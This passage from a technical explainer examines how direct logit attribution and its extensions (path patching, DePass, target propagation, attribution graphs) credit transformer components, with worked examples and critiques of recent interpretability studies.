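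Their criticism is right about what a vote can establish, but it doesn't show how often published readings are wrong. Their models have at most four layers and perform simple tasks such as sorting and copying. Their method needs a version of the model with linear normalisation, and it depends on knowing which heads read the component. There are only a few such heads in a pruned program, but there may be hundreds in a large language model. The method can also give a wrong reading when a path crosses a second MLP layer after a head has blended several positions, because an MLP's response to a blend of inputs isn't the same as a blend of its responses to each input. Their software warns about such cases.

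### Why early layers decode to nonsense

The same argument explains why the logit lens often gives nonsense in early layers. In GPT-2 small, the output of a first-layer head is part of the input to 12 MLP layers and 132 later heads, each with a query, a key and a value matrix. Training can make the output useful to any of these. A head in the last layer has only one MLP layer and the unembedding after it, so its output is much more likely to make sense as votes.

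Unembedding any vector, even a random one, gives a list of ten highest-scoring tokens, so the method never fails visibly. A component may be doing something important for later layers even if its list looks meaningless, and tokens that look meaningful may be a side effect.

*Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (2026) scores heads by their direct contributions to the answer when a model has to find information whose wording differs from the question's. In Gemma-3-12B, several first-layer heads scored highly, but ablating heads one at a time did not identify them as important. The paper attributes this to other heads compensating for each missing one. The heads' votes may also be incidental, with later layers overwriting or not using them. Ablating the whole group at once would help distinguish the two explanations, since removing incidental votes should have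 little effect even then.

### Neurons that act through later heads

CLIP, a model from OpenAI that relates images to text, is an extreme case of indirect action. Its image encoder is a transformer that treats patches of an image as tokens and takes its output from an added class token. A neuron's activation on a patch therefore contributes nothing directly to the output. Even at the class token, the MLP layers' direct contributions barely vary across images.

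Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2024), in *Interpreting the Second-Order Effects of Neurons in CLIP*, followed each neuron's output through one later attention head and then to the output. Let $n_i$ be the neuron's activation on token $i$, $o$ its output vector, $A_{h,i}$ the attention of a later head $h$ from the class token to token $i$, and $P$ the matrix that plays the role of the unembedding. Leaving out normalisation, the neuron's second-order effect is

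$$\sum_h \sum_i \big(n_i \, A_{h,i}\big) \, \big(P \, W_{OV}^{h} \, o\big)$$

The first bracket depends on the image and measures how active the neuron is in the places the head attends to. The second depends only on the model's weights and gives the direction in which the head moves the output. The formula is exact for this route if the attention weights are held fixed, but it leaves out any effect the neuron has on the attention weights, through later MLP layers or through chains of several heads.

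In a 12-layer CLIP model, the neurons with the largest second-order effects were in layers 8 to 10, just before the attention layers with the largest direct effects. Each neuron mattered for less than 2% of images. Gandelsman and colleagues then compared two ways of removing all the neurons in layer 9 and measured how well the model classified images:

| What they replaced with its average | Accuracy afterwards | Variation along a single direction |
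|---|---|---|
| The neurons' activations, with later layers free to respond | 52.3% | 11.0% |
| Only the second-order effects | 29.6% | 48.2% |

They attribute the smaller damage in the first row to self-repair. The 29.6% therefore describes how much these routes carry in the ordinary run, and the 52.3% is the better guide to how the model performs without the neurons. (Gandelsman and colleagues call the first row the indirect effect, but it corresponds to the total effect as defined earlier.)

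The last column shows the share of a neuron's effect that lies along its main direction. Because the second-order effects are nearly one-dimensional, Gandelsman and colleagues could describe each neuron with a short list of words. One neuron's list includes "snowy" and "frost" but also "closings". They used such mixtures to generate images that CLIP misclassifies, which is good evidence that the descriptions reflect something the model uses. Counting only direct contributions would have revealed almost nothing about these neurons.

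### When the omission is harmless

Leaving out indirect components is correct if the question is which components write the answer. *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (2023) studied how a Chinchilla model answers multiple-choice questions and found 45 heads and MLP layers that recovered almost all of the model's performance through their direct effects alone. The researchers took this as a sign that these components are near the end of the circuit. They then patched each one to measure its total effect, which differed from its direct effect, possibly because of other paths through the model. The vote count worked well here for finding where to start tracing backwards.

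In the logit-contribution study, the retrieval heads with the highest scores were mostly in the upper layers. When heads were ablated one at a time, most of the ten with the largest effects were also there, in layers 22 to 35 of Qwen3-8B and 35 to 45 of Gemma-3-12B. This suggests the pattern isn't just an artefact of counting direct contributions. In Gemma-3-27B, removing the few heads with the highest direct scores did more damage than removing the same number ranked by attention alone. For longer lists, removing the heads ranked by attention did more damage. Direct contributions may identify the few heads that write the answer, while a longer list has to include heads that help in other ways.

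The omission also matters little in the last layers, because heads and neurons there have few later components to act through.

This omission matters when someone uses votes to locate the important work in a model. In the model that *Through the Looking Glass* studies, the later half of the layers had about twice the direct contribution of the earlier half. Yet removing the 16 largest contributors from the later half changed 32% of the predictions, compared with 29% for the earlier half.

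## How can a vote count be tested?

A vote count describes one run of a model. Anyone who wants to draw a wider conclusion from it, such as that a certain layer causes a certain kind of error, has to test that conclusion. Each of these tests can catch a different mistake:

| Test | Mistake it can catch |
|---|---|
| Add up all the votes and constant terms and compare the total with the logit | A missing term, or votes on the wrong scale |
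| Use prompts with different right answers | Crediting a component that votes for the same token every time |
| Feed the component unrelated text | Crediting a vote that doesn't depend on the prompt |
| Remove components one at a time, then together | Crediting votes that later components cancel, or missing backups |
| Remove random sets of the same size from the same layers | Mistaking the damage that any removal does for a specific role |
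| Repeat everything on correct and wrong answers | Blaming a component for errors when it does the same thing in correct answers |
| Choose components on one batch of prompts and test them on another | Picking components whose votes were large by chance |

Testing on unrelated text showed that the GELU-4L head's vote for "bottom" had nothing to do with cupboards. *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability* runs most of the other tests on one type of error. It is a recent preprint whose last test was run in September 2026, so its results are provisional.

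### Layers that write a plus or a minus

The researchers asked five open models to calculate the determinants of 4×4 matrices and to integrate by parts. Both tasks involve many plus and minus signs, and the models often wrote one wrong sign and then did the rest of the calculation correctly. In one case, Qwen-2.5-72B wrote a minus where the rule for determinants requires a plus, and answered 323 instead of 83.

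For each solution, the researchers replayed the model's own text up to the token before the sign and counted each MLP layer's vote for the written sign over the other. The written sign's lead is its logit minus the other sign's logit. Most of the votes came from a few layers near the end, such as layers 77 and 79 in Llama-3.3-70B, which has 80 layers numbered from 0.

Comparing cases where the model wrote a minus with cases where it wrote a plus showed that these layers work in two ways. The preprint calls a layer a stamp if it votes for minus whatever the model writes, and an amplifier if it votes for whichever sign the model writes. The table gives average votes for the written sign on determinants that the models got wrong:

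| Layer | Model wrote minus | Model wrote plus | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, layer 75 | +1.74 | −0.72 | Stamp |
| Gemma, layer 58 | +2.18 | −0.98 | Stamp |
| Llama, layer 79 | +1.13 | +2.99 | Amplifier |
| Phi, layer 39 | +0.97 | +1.56 | Amplifier |
| Mistral, layer 39 | +0.18 | −0.14 | Unclear |

The first column can't distinguish stamps from amplifiers, because both vote for minus when the model writes minus. Qwen wrote a minus in all 111 integration-by-parts cases, so those cases can't show which type its layers are. A layer also doesn't always behave as the same type. On determinants that Gemma got right, layer 58 voted for the written sign in both columns, so it looked like an amplifier.

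Qwen's embedding gives an extreme example of a vote that doesn't depend on the problem. In 230 of 288 determinant cases, the token before the sign was the closing brace and bracket of a formula. The logit lens, applied before any layer had run, put minus ahead by 4.80 on average in these cases, whether the answer was right or wrong. The lead predicted from the token's embedding alone is 4.87. Later layers reversed this lead before the model output a sign, so the embedding's vote didn't decide the answer.

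Calling the layer an "amplifier" implies that it responds to a decision made earlier. The votes don't establish this, since the layer could instead be responding to the same features of the problem as earlier layers.

### Removing one layer and removing five

The researchers chose the layers on 1,000 cases and tested them on 2,253 new ones. Removing one layer's contribution to the sign usually had little effect. Outside Llama, no single layer lowered the wrong sign's lead by more than 0.63 logits. In Llama, the last layer lowered it by 1.79 on determinants and 3.46 on integration by parts. The researchers then removed five layers at once and compared the result with 40 random sets of five:

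| Model and task | Largest drop from one layer | Second largest | Drop from all five | Average drop from random sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, determinants | 1.79 | 1.39 | 4.25 | 0.67 |
| Llama, integration | 3.46 | 2.62 | 7.09 | 0.29 |
| Qwen, determinants | 0.46 | 0.42 | 2.52 | 0.42 |
| Gemma, determinants | 0.52 | 0.38 | 1.24 | −0.49 |
| Mistral, determinants | 0.15 | 0.08 | 0.32 | 0.23 |
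| Phi, determinants | 0.21 | 0.17 | 0.19 | 2.70 |

In the first three rows, the average drop was larger than for any of the 40 random sets, so the chosen layers matter more than arbitrary ones. But in Llama, removing the chosen layers clearly did more damage than removing random sets in only 91 of the 192 determinant cases. Removing the chosen layers reversed the sign in 41 cases, compared with an average of 11.5 for the random sets.

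The preprint attributes the small effects of single layers to redundancy, meaning that the remaining layers compensate for the missing one. Its numbers only partly support this. In Qwen, the two largest single-layer effects are 0.46 and 0.42, so the effects of five layers add up to at most 0.46 + 4 × 0.42 = 2.14. The joint drop was 2.52, so redundancy accounts for at least 0.38 of it, but addition could account for the rest. In Llama, the effects of the two strongest layers already add up to 3.18 of the 4.25 drop on determinants.

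The votes show why Qwen's single layers had so little effect. On the new determinant errors, layers 75 and 78 had average votes for the wrong sign of 0.47 and 0.57, and removing them reduced support for the wrong sign by 0.42 and 0.46. The averages are small because both layers push towards minus. This supports the error when Qwen wrongly wrote a minus and opposes it when Qwen wrongly wrote a plus, so the votes largely cancel. Reporting the two kinds of error separately would have shown the layers' influence better.

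### What averages leave in place

In Phi, unlike the other models, removing the five chosen layers hardly changed the lead. Removing random sets did much more damage, perhaps because they included earlier layers whose outputs many later components read. The researchers then took the 15 MLP layers with the largest votes and replaced each layer's output with its average. This reduced the wrong sign's lead on determinants by only 1.34, compared with a median lead of 17.8. They conclude that many layers write Phi's sign redundantly and that its lead is too large to overturn.

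However, if a layer writes the same thing in nearly every case, its average output still contains it. Phi wrote a minus in 181 of its 211 determinant errors, so if the averages came from similar cases, they would contain much of the push towards minus. This kind of ablation would therefore leave a stamp almost intact. The researchers similarly explain that patching a stamp's output from correct solutions into wrong ones repairs almost nothing because the output is much the same in both.

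Layer 39 allows a rough check because it is Phi's last layer, so no later layer can compensate for its loss. Its average vote for the wrong sign was 1.16, yet removing it alone lowered the lead by only 0.17. One appendix describes this test as deleting the part of the output that affects the choice between plus and minus, and another describes it as replacing the output with an average. In a separate experiment, the researchers subtracted three times that part of the layer's output, and the lead fell by 3.55, or about 1.18 per multiple, which is close to the vote of 1.16. The drop of only 0.17 therefore seems to come from averaging the output rather than deleting part of it.

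Phi's response to the 15-layer ablation is thus weak evidence for redundancy, and there is better evidence for a large lead. Subtracting the sign-related part of the output at two layers, together with switching off some attention heads, reduced the lead by 6.70 but changed no answers, because the lead had averaged about 19.5.

### Correct answers as well as wrong ones

The votes on wrong answers might suggest that the late layers cause errors, so the researchers tested this by intervening on correct answers too. They defined a sign direction as the difference between the unembedding vectors of minus and plus. At two late layers, they subtracted three times the part of the output along this direction. Subtracting that part once would delete a layer's vote, so subtracting it three times turns a vote of 1 for minus into a vote of 2 for plus.

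| Model, determinants | Wrong minus changed | Wrong plus changed | Correct minus changed | Correct plus changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 35% | 43% | 95% | 0% |
| Qwen | 28% | 0% | 42% | 0% |
| Gemma | 39% | 2% | 59% | 10% |
| Mistral | 34% | 55% | 63% | 79% |
| Phi | 3% | 3% | 1% | 4% |

In every model except Phi, the intervention damaged a larger share of the correct minus signs than it changed of the wrong ones. Without the third column, which shows this damage, the intervention would look like a repair. The layers push towards a sign, and their votes don't distinguish a correct minus from a wrong one.

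The second column partly supports the division into two types. Reversing a stamp's vote for minus shouldn't hurt a plus, and Qwen and Gemma changed almost none of their plus signs. Reversing an amplifier should hurt either sign, and Llama changed 43% of its wrong plus signs. But Llama changed none of its 72 correct plus signs, which isn't expected of an amplifier.

These results confirm the votes less than they seem to, because the researchers subtracted the same direction that defines the votes. Subtracting it just before the output has to lower the lead of minus, unless a later component compensates. Subtracting a random direction of the same size changed only 1 of 923 answers, but this control is easy to pass because a random direction barely affects the difference between two particular tokens' logits.

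The Gemma figures also need a caveat, because the main results use layers 58 and 60, which the researchers identified from the new data. Before the test, they had registered layers 55 and 58 and predicted a positive average vote for layer 58, but its average on the new cases was −0.35. Across all models, 23 of their 29 registered predictions held.

### Gemma's heads with no votes

The ablations also covered single attention heads, and the effects didn't match the votes in either direction. A head in Phi's layer 36 had the largest votes of any head in the study, 2.89 on determinants and 3.99 on integration. Ablating it lowered the lead on determinants by 0.46 in one run and not at all in a repeat.

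In Gemma, even the strongest head's vote was about zero on both tasks. But zeroing one head in layer 60 lowered the lead on integration by 0.45, and zeroing another raised it by 0.51. Zeroing all the heads that seemed to support the wrong sign lowered the lead by 0.80, while zeroing control heads had almost no effect. The preprint's explanation is that the heads act through later MLP layers. That is possible, although Gemma has only 62 layers, so only the MLP in layer 60 and all of layer 61 come after the heads in layer 60.

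The extra RMSNorm that Gemma 3 applies to the combined output of a layer's heads may be a simpler explanation. Suppose this output has a root mean square of 0.01 and the gain is one. The RMSNorm then multiplies everything by 100, so a head's vote of 0.004 becomes 0.4. An analyst who records the vote before this step would report it as zero.

The preprint doesn't mention this step, and its checks wouldn't catch the mistake. The researchers verified that the heads' votes add up to the vote of their attention layer, but this would also be true if they had recorded both too early. They don't report whether the votes of all components add up to the final lead. The near-zero votes for every head are consistent with a scale error but don't prove one. The MLP votes have plausible sizes, but MLP outputs pass through a separate RMSNorm, so those sizes are little evidence about the heads.

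Two measurements could settle the question. One is to recount the votes after the extra RMSNorm and check the full sum. The other is to repeat the head ablations with the later MLP layers and the last attention layer held at their recorded outputs. If the ablations then have no effect, the heads act through those components. If they still have one, the reported zeros are wrong.

### Is it circular to remove the heads with the largest votes?

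A researcher who selects heads because they raise the answer's logit, then removes them and finds that the answer gets worse, may only have confirmed that the selection worked. *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* addresses this objection.

The model must find a fact in 1,000 to 5,000 tokens of unrelated text, and the question uses different words from the fact. A head might attend to "Eiffel Tower" but vote for the name "Yuki". The researchers split each head's vote for the answer by source position. A head's score is the total vote from the fact's tokens minus the average vote from an equal length of other text. For example, a head that adds 0.005 from every token scores zero, however long the text is, because its votes don't depend on the fact.

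They then ablated the heads with the highest scores and measured the overlap between the model's answers and the correct ones. In Qwen3-8B, removing 50 heads lowered this overlap from 0.401 to 0.000. Removing 50 heads chosen by an existing attention-based method lowered it to 0.292, and removing random heads had little effect.

To answer the charge of circularity, they ablated the heads with the most negative scores, which they describe as contributing just as strongly to the answer's logit, but from irrelevant positions. If removing any heads with large contributions hurt performance, removing these should have hurt it too, but performance stayed near the baseline.

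This control has two weaknesses. First, a head can also get a very negative score by writing against the answer when it reads the fact, and removing such a head should help the model. Second, the ablation replaces only the head's query with an average. This stops the head from attending selectively to the right passage, but a head that collects small contributions from all over the text might keep most of its vote. Ablating that head would then be harmless because the ablation removed very little.

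Other tests in the study are more informative. Removing the 50 highest-scoring heads left the models' arithmetic and their recall of facts from training near the baseline, so these heads aren't simply important for all output. In Qwen3-8B, removing them also lowered accuracy from 0.55 to 0.08 on a benchmark of questions that combine several facts, which the researchers hadn't used to choose the heads. The transfer to this benchmark was less clear in both Gemma models and in OLMo-3.1-32B, where removing the heads selected by attention did more damage.

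The researchers also tested whether votes improve on a measure that takes less compute, the same score calculated from attention weights alone. With 50 heads removed, the remaining overlap in Qwen3-8B was 0.148 for the attention-only score and 0.000 for votes. In Qwen3-32B, the figures were 0.346 and 0.077. The two scores did about equally well in two other models, so counting votes helps in some models but not all.

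The votes were worse at identifying heads that matter individually. In Qwen3-8B, only 2 of the top 10 heads by votes were also in the top 10 by activation patching, and in Gemma-3-12B only 3 were. The researchers recommend treating the selected heads as a group, which matches what they tested.

### Ranking by votes and choosing by intervention

Another way to limit circularity is to use votes only to make a shortlist, then make the final choice using interventions. Li, Khargonekar and Shen (2026), in *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers*, did this with Pythia-410M. Their prompts contain 200 symbols, each B or C, followed by a fixed ending. They measured how much the logit difference between two unrelated words, "various" and "successful", changed when the number of Bs rose from 50 to 150. Neither word is correct, so this change, which they call the count effect, measures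 only how the model responds to the symbols.

They calculated how much each head's vote changed between the two counts, and kept the 192 heads with the largest changes out of 384. After testing these heads one at a time, they kept 48. They then built a set of up to 12 heads, at each step adding the head that most improved the set's joint result on two tests:

- **Removal:** zero the set's outputs and measure how much of the count effect disappears.
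- **Recovery:** replace the outputs with averages from prompts with the other count, and measure how closely the answer moves to the one for that count.

The tests catch different errors. Removing the heads can weaken the effect just by disrupting the model. Recovery can succeed even if the rest of the model would produce the effect without these heads.

| Order of symbols | Count effect | Heads chosen | Share removed | Share removed by random heads |
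|---|---|---|---|---|
| All Bs first | 0.239 | 1 | 91% | 2% |
| All Cs first | 1.965 | 12 | 66% | 4% |
| Alternating | 1.659 | 3 | 92% | 6% |
| Random | 3.184 | About 7 | 87% | 7% |

The random heads came from the same layers as the chosen ones. This is a fairer control than drawing them from anywhere in the model, because the damage from removing a layer depends on its depth. The single head in the first row is less impressive than it looks, since the whole effect there is only 0.239 logits.

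Li and colleagues prove that if the prediction error for a set of heads is at most $\varepsilon$, then the set's removal and recovery effects differ from its summed change in votes by at most $\varepsilon$. They don't assume that votes predict the result of an intervention, and their proof doesn't guarantee that $\varepsilon$ is small. An error of 0.1 would be 3% of the count effect for the random order but 42% when all the Bs come first.

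Testing heads jointly gave somewhat better sets than ranking them by how well each recovers the effect alone. The sum of the removal and recovery scores, which is 2 for a perfect set, was 1.69 for the joint method with the random order and 1.52 for the ranking. The shortlist still depends on votes, but it keeps half of all heads, so it is less likely to exclude one that acts only through later components.

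Li and colleagues also tested the same sets of heads on other inputs. The sets kept most of their influence with other counts but often failed when the order of the symbols changed. With eight heads per set, recovery scores on an order other than the one used to select the heads ranged from −0.84 to 0.89. A negative score means that patching brought the answer no closer to its target than doing nothing.

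The test least like the original prompts used ordinary sentences. The model read 16 reports, such as "the item is open" or "the item is not closed", and had to say whether one state had more support than the other. The researchers had selected eight heads using only symbol prompts with yes/no answers. Zeroing these heads lowered accuracy on the ordinary sentences by 8.2 percentage points, compared with 0.8 for random heads from the same layers. The heads therefore affect the model's answers to more than the artificial prompts, at least in this one small model.

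## Can indirect routes be added to the count?

Several methods extend the vote count so that an early component gets credit for what later components do with its output. To keep the credits additive, they hold some of the model's nonlinear steps at their values from the ordinary run. Each method therefore misses any influence a component has by changing the values that method holds fixed.

### A two-step example

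Suppose an early head has a direct vote of 0.2 for "Paris". A neuron in a later MLP layer reads the head's output and adds 1.5 to the same logit. Without the head, the neuron would add nothing. $S$ stays fixed throughout.

DLA attributes 0.2 to the head and 1.5 to the neuron. Ablating the head lowers the logit by 1.7. A frozen-gate method is meant to estimate the head's whole influence without an ablation. In many recent models, a neuron's activation is the product of two numbers it computes from the stream. One is the content, and the other is a gate that controls how much of the content gets through. If the analyst holds the gate at its recorded value, the activation is linear in the content, so the neuron's vote can be split among the components that supplied the content.

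The credit for the head then depends on how the head drives the neuron. In each row below, the gate is 1, the content is 3, and the neuron's vote is 0.5 per unit of activation.

| What the head does to the neuron | DLA | Frozen gate | Ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplies all the content, while other components keep the gate open | 0.2 | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| Supplies 4 of the content, while other components supply −1 and the gate closes if the total is negative | 0.2 | 2.2 | 1.7 |
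| Opens the gate, while other components supply the content | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1.7 |

The frozen-gate credits add up to 1.7 in every row, because the other components get 0, −0.5 and 1.5. But in the last row the head gets no credit for the neuron's vote, just as in DLA.

Ablation has a different problem in the last row. Removing the head causes a drop of 1.7, and removing the components that supply the content causes a drop of 1.5. These drops add up to 3.2, although the head and the neuron together contribute only 1.7. No additive method can match both ablations, because a product has no unique split between its factors.

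### Expanding the model into paths

The path expansion that Elhage and colleagues used for transformers without MLP layers extends the sum furthest in principle. A path through two heads behaves like a head of its own, which they call a virtual attention head. Its attention pattern is $A^{h_2}A^{h_1}$ and its output-value matrix is $W_{OV}^{h_2}W_{OV}^{h_1}$. Two heads that each look one token back, for example, together copy information from two tokens back.

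If attention patterns and scale factors stay at their recorded values, the path terms add up exactly to the logit, but there are too many to examine one by one. If we ignore MLP layers and token positions, GPT-2 small has 9,504 paths through two heads and 380,160 through three. At each of the 12 layers, a path can skip the layer or pass through one of its 12 heads, so there are $13^{12}$ paths in total, or about 23 trillion.

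Elhage and colleagues measured the importance of long paths without listing them. They ran the model once and saved its attention patterns. They then reran it with those patterns fixed and kept every head's output out of the residual stream, so that only the direct path from the embedding remained, but saved what the heads would have written. In each later run, they inserted the outputs saved from the previous run and saved the new ones, which added paths with one more head. The change in loss between consecutive runs measures the contribution of the paths just added. The number of runs grows with the length of the paths, not with how many there are.

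Elhage and colleagues found that two-head paths had little effect on the loss in their two-layer model, though they speculate that such paths matter more in larger models. But the same model had induction heads, which depend on a previous-token head. The expansion of the logits takes the induction heads' attention patterns as given, so even an exact sum over paths can leave out the previous-token head's effect on those patterns. Elhage and colleagues had to expand the attention scores separately to find that head.

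### Patching one path

Path patching, which Wang and colleagues used to find the S-Inhibition Heads, measures the effect of one route at a time while keeping the heads outside that route frozen. In the two-step example, it would measure an effect of 0.2 for the head's direct route to the logit and 1.5 for its route to the neuron, even if the head only opens the gate.

The effects of different paths needn't sum to their combined effect. Suppose two heads each supply 2 to a neuron whose activation is its input minus 3, or zero if that is negative. The activation is 1, and blocking either head's route reduces it to zero, so each route appears to be responsible for the whole activation.

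Path patching is also slow. GPT-2 small has 9,504 pairs of heads in different layers. Each pair can connect through a query, a key or a value, which gives 28,512 connections, and each connection needs its own runs. Wang and colleagues avoided most of these runs by working backwards from the logits and testing only routes into heads they had already found. Chen and colleagues also object that path patching needs a contrasting prompt designed for the question, and that some prompts have no suitable contrast.

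### Carrying the pieces forward

*DePass* (Hong, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) splits the stream into pieces, such as one per input token or one per head, and carries each piece separately through the remaining layers. It holds attention patterns, neuron activations and normalisation scales at their recorded values. This makes the attention layers linear, so each piece passes through them independently.

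The MLP layers need an extra rule because a neuron has only one activation for all the pieces. If piece $m$ contributes $a_m$ to the neuron's input, Hong and colleagues give it this share of the neuron's output:

$$\alpha_m = \frac{e^{a_m}}{\sum_{m'} e^{a_{m'}}}$$

The shares sum to one, so in every layer the pieces sum exactly to the stream, and the final credits sum to the logit.

Any rule whose shares add up to one would also give an exact sum, though, so that doesn't support this particular rule. If three pieces contribute 1, 0 and 0 to a neuron's input, their shares are 58%, 21% and 21%, so the two pieces that contributed nothing still get credit. If the neuron in the second row of the two-step example were treated as an ordinary neuron without a separate gate, the head would get 99.3% of the neuron's vote and a total credit of 1.69. That total is very close to the ablation effect, but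 the components that opposed the neuron would get a small positive credit.

Hong and colleagues tested the method by masking the input tokens it credited most. In the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, this lowered the probability of the right answer more than masking the tokens chosen by gradients or attention weights. When they kept only each method's top tokens, all the methods did about equally well.

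In another experiment, they gave models misleading information with a question, then masked the tokens that contributed most to an internal signal of untruthfulness. On one set of factual prompts, Llama 2 7B's accuracy with the misleading text was 10% with no masking, 26% with an earlier masking method and 43% with theirs. But on multiple-choice questions, the earlier method did better in both Qwen2 models, with 60% against 52% in the smaller one. These experiments test credit for input tokens, so they are weaker evidence about credit for heads and neurons.

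### Carrying the target backward

Jantsch, Koh and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-wise Target Propagation*, work in the opposite direction. Layer-wise Target Propagation (LTP) starts from the answer's unembedding vector and carries it back through the layers, adding at each layer the directions that would raise the logit by way of that layer. The result is a separate target vector $t^{(l)}_i$ for each layer $l$ and position $i$, and the credit of an output $c$ written there is

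$$\text{credit}(c) = c \cdot t^{(l)}_i$$

One forward and one backward pass give the credit of every component at every position, including components that DLA leaves out because they wrote at an earlier token.

LTP holds the normalisation scales fixed. Unlike DePass, it gives credit for opening gates and for changing where a head attends, using linear approximations of the gate and the attention softmax. To avoid counting the same vote several times, it sends half of a neuron's credit back through the content and half through the gate. It sends half of a head's credit back through the values and a quarter each through the queries and keys. The head would therefore get $0.2 + 0.5 \times 1.5 = 0.95$ in both the first and last rows of the two-step example.

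Jantsch and colleagues chose these weights as a compromise. The ranking of input tokens was best with 50% to 70% of the weight on contents and values, but the ranking of components was best with only about 20%, so they use 50% throughout.

The credits don't sum exactly to the logit, because the softmax approximation includes a constant term that absorbs part of the credit. Jantsch and colleagues put the loss at about 2.3% per layer, which would come to about 74% over the 32 layers of Llama 3.1 8B. This matches the average gap of 0.73 that they report at the input, which suggests that only around a quarter of the logit is still accounted for there. A simpler gradient method had a gap of 1.01.

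They compared LTP with exact activation patching for all 1,024 heads in the same model, on 200 name prompts of the Mary-and-John kind:

| Comparison | Result |
|---|---|
| Rank correlation over all heads | 0.39 |
| Ordinary correlation over all heads | 0.80 |
| Heads shared by the two top-20 lists | 14 |
| Rank correlation over heads with a clear causal effect | 0.905 |

Jantsch and colleagues attribute the 0.39 to about 900 heads that have a negligible causal effect. A rank correlation gives these heads as much weight as the important ones, although their order is mostly noise. This explanation is plausible, and the ordinary correlation of 0.80 suggests that LTP doesn't give many of them large credits. But the 0.905 covers only heads that patching had already shown to matter, so it can't reveal heads that LTP credits by mistake. The size of LTP's scores for the other 900 would reveal them.

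Jantsch and colleagues also admit that LTP misses suppressing heads, because it explains a logit rather than a probability and so gives a head no credit for lowering a competing token's logit. Their example, the negative heads in GPT-2 small, is less convincing because those heads lower the logit of the correct name itself, so their direct votes should appear with a minus sign. Starting from a logit difference would also count a head's effect on the competing token, and Jantsch and colleagues suggest something similar.

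They also ranked heads and neurons by credit and restored them in order, starting with the highest. On the name prompts, the probability of the right answer rose above 140% of its value in the full model, then fell as opposing components were restored. LTP had the best total score on factual prompts, but on the name prompts, ranking heads by the size of their activations scored higher, at 92.9 to LTP's 86.9. If a small set of components makes the right answer more probable than it is in the full model, the set probably leaves out components that oppose that answer. A high score is therefore evidence that LTP finds supporting components, but not that the set reproduces the model.

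### Passing each vote back

In a preprint from May 2026, Chen and colleagues start by using DLA to calculate each component's vote. They divide each vote among the source positions or neurons that produced it, then divide those shares among the earlier components that supplied them, and repeat until all the credit reaches the input. They hold attention weights, neuron activations and the LayerNorm scale fixed. At each head, they send a third of the credit back through each of the query, key and value.

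Credit is conserved except when contributions nearly cancel. If two components contribute 1.0 and −0.9, dividing each by their sum of 0.1 would give them 10 and −9 times the credit being divided. To prevent this, Chen and colleagues set a minimum for the divisor, in this case 1.52, which gives shares of 0.66 and −0.59. These shares add to 0.07, so most of the credit is lost at that step.

Chen and colleagues contrast their method with Information Flow Routes, an earlier technique that also traces influence back through the stream but scores each component by how close its output is to the sum it is added to. These scores are never negative and don't depend on which token the analyst asks about. On prompts with three different names, Information Flow Routes gave the third name 7.2% of the credit whether the target was that name or the second one. Their method gave the third name 23.9% when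 it was the target and 8.7% when the second name was.

The method also recovered the known connections in GPT-2 small, matching what Wang and colleagues found by path patching. Across 100 name prompts, the S-Inhibition Heads had a median rank of 1 among the heads that feed the Name Movers' queries and 10 among those that feed their keys. Separate scores for how strongly one component feeds another predicted the damage from cutting the connection between them, with rank correlations of 0.72 to 0.96 within layers in five Pythia models.

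However, the ranking of heads left out the first layer. Components there got high credit on every prompt, even after Chen and colleagues replaced the repeated name with a third name, which removed the task. The heads that path patching had identified mostly lost their credit after this change. Separating the two groups therefore required a contrasting prompt, although one of the method's main attractions is that it doesn't need one. The check wasn't possible for the greater-than task, another well-studied test of GPT-2 small, because it had no suitable contrast.

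Chen and colleagues calculate the total credit of each input token without listing paths. To identify individual paths, they have to drop any credit below 0.001, so they can miss an influence spread across many weak paths.

### Graphs of replacement features

In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) replace the neurons, so they don't need the rule for dividing a neuron's output. They train a cross-layer transcoder, a network that imitates a model's MLP layers with sparse features. Each feature reads the stream at one layer and can write to the output of that MLP layer and all later ones. For each prompt, they add error terms to correct the transcoder's mistakes, and hold attention patterns and normalisation scales at their recorded values.

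The result is an attribution graph. Its nodes are features, token embeddings, error terms and logits, and each edge is one node's direct contribution to another. The edges into a feature add up exactly to its input, apart from a threshold, and the edges into a logit add up like votes.

To measure indirect influence, Ameisen and colleagues replace the edges with their absolute values and scale them so that the edges into each node add up to 1. If $A$ is the resulting matrix, the sum over paths of every length is

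$$B = A + A^2 + A^3 + \cdots = (I - A)^{-1} - I$$

This gives the total over all paths with one matrix inversion. In the second row of the two-step example, with features in place of the head and neuron, the logit receives 0.2 directly from the head and 1.5 from the neuron, or shares of 0.12 and 0.88. The neuron receives 4 from the head and −1 from elsewhere, or shares of 0.8 and 0.2. The head's influence is $0.12 + 0.88 \times 0.8 = 0.82$, and the opposing components have an influence of 0.18. Because the shares use absolute values, influence doesn't distinguish support from opposition, so it ranks nodes but doesn't split the logit among them.

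Influence predicted the effect of ablating a feature on the model's output better than direct contributions did, which is decent evidence that following indirect routes helps. Between pairs of features, influence and the effect of ablation had a rank correlation of 0.72. But when the researchers changed a feature in both the original model and its replacement, the directions of the resulting changes had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 one layer later, and the errors grew over further layers, especially in the size of the changes. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that one reason is that the replacement's normalisation doesn't respond to the change.

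The features also miss part of what the MLP layers do. Without error terms, the largest transcoder for an 18-layer model gave the same next token as the original model on only half of a set of prompts that excluded very easy predictions. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, object more generally that replacement functions are hard to relate to the weights that do the computing. They instead split the weights into small parts and trace influence between those parts. They have so far done this in a four-layer model with 67 million parameters.

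### What the frozen steps hide

These methods fix one fault of DLA by crediting a component for what later heads copy from it and for what later MLP layers add in response. They differ in how they treat effects that pass through attention patterns, and none of them covers effects on $S$.

| Method | Credit for what later heads copy | Credit for changing where later heads attend | Credit for changing $S$ |
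|---|---|---|---|
| DLA | No | No | No |
| Path expansion of the logits | Yes | No | No |
| DePass | Yes | No | No |
| Layer-wise Target Propagation | Yes | Approximately | No |
| Chen and colleagues' method | Yes | A fixed share | No |
| Attribution graphs | Yes | No | No |

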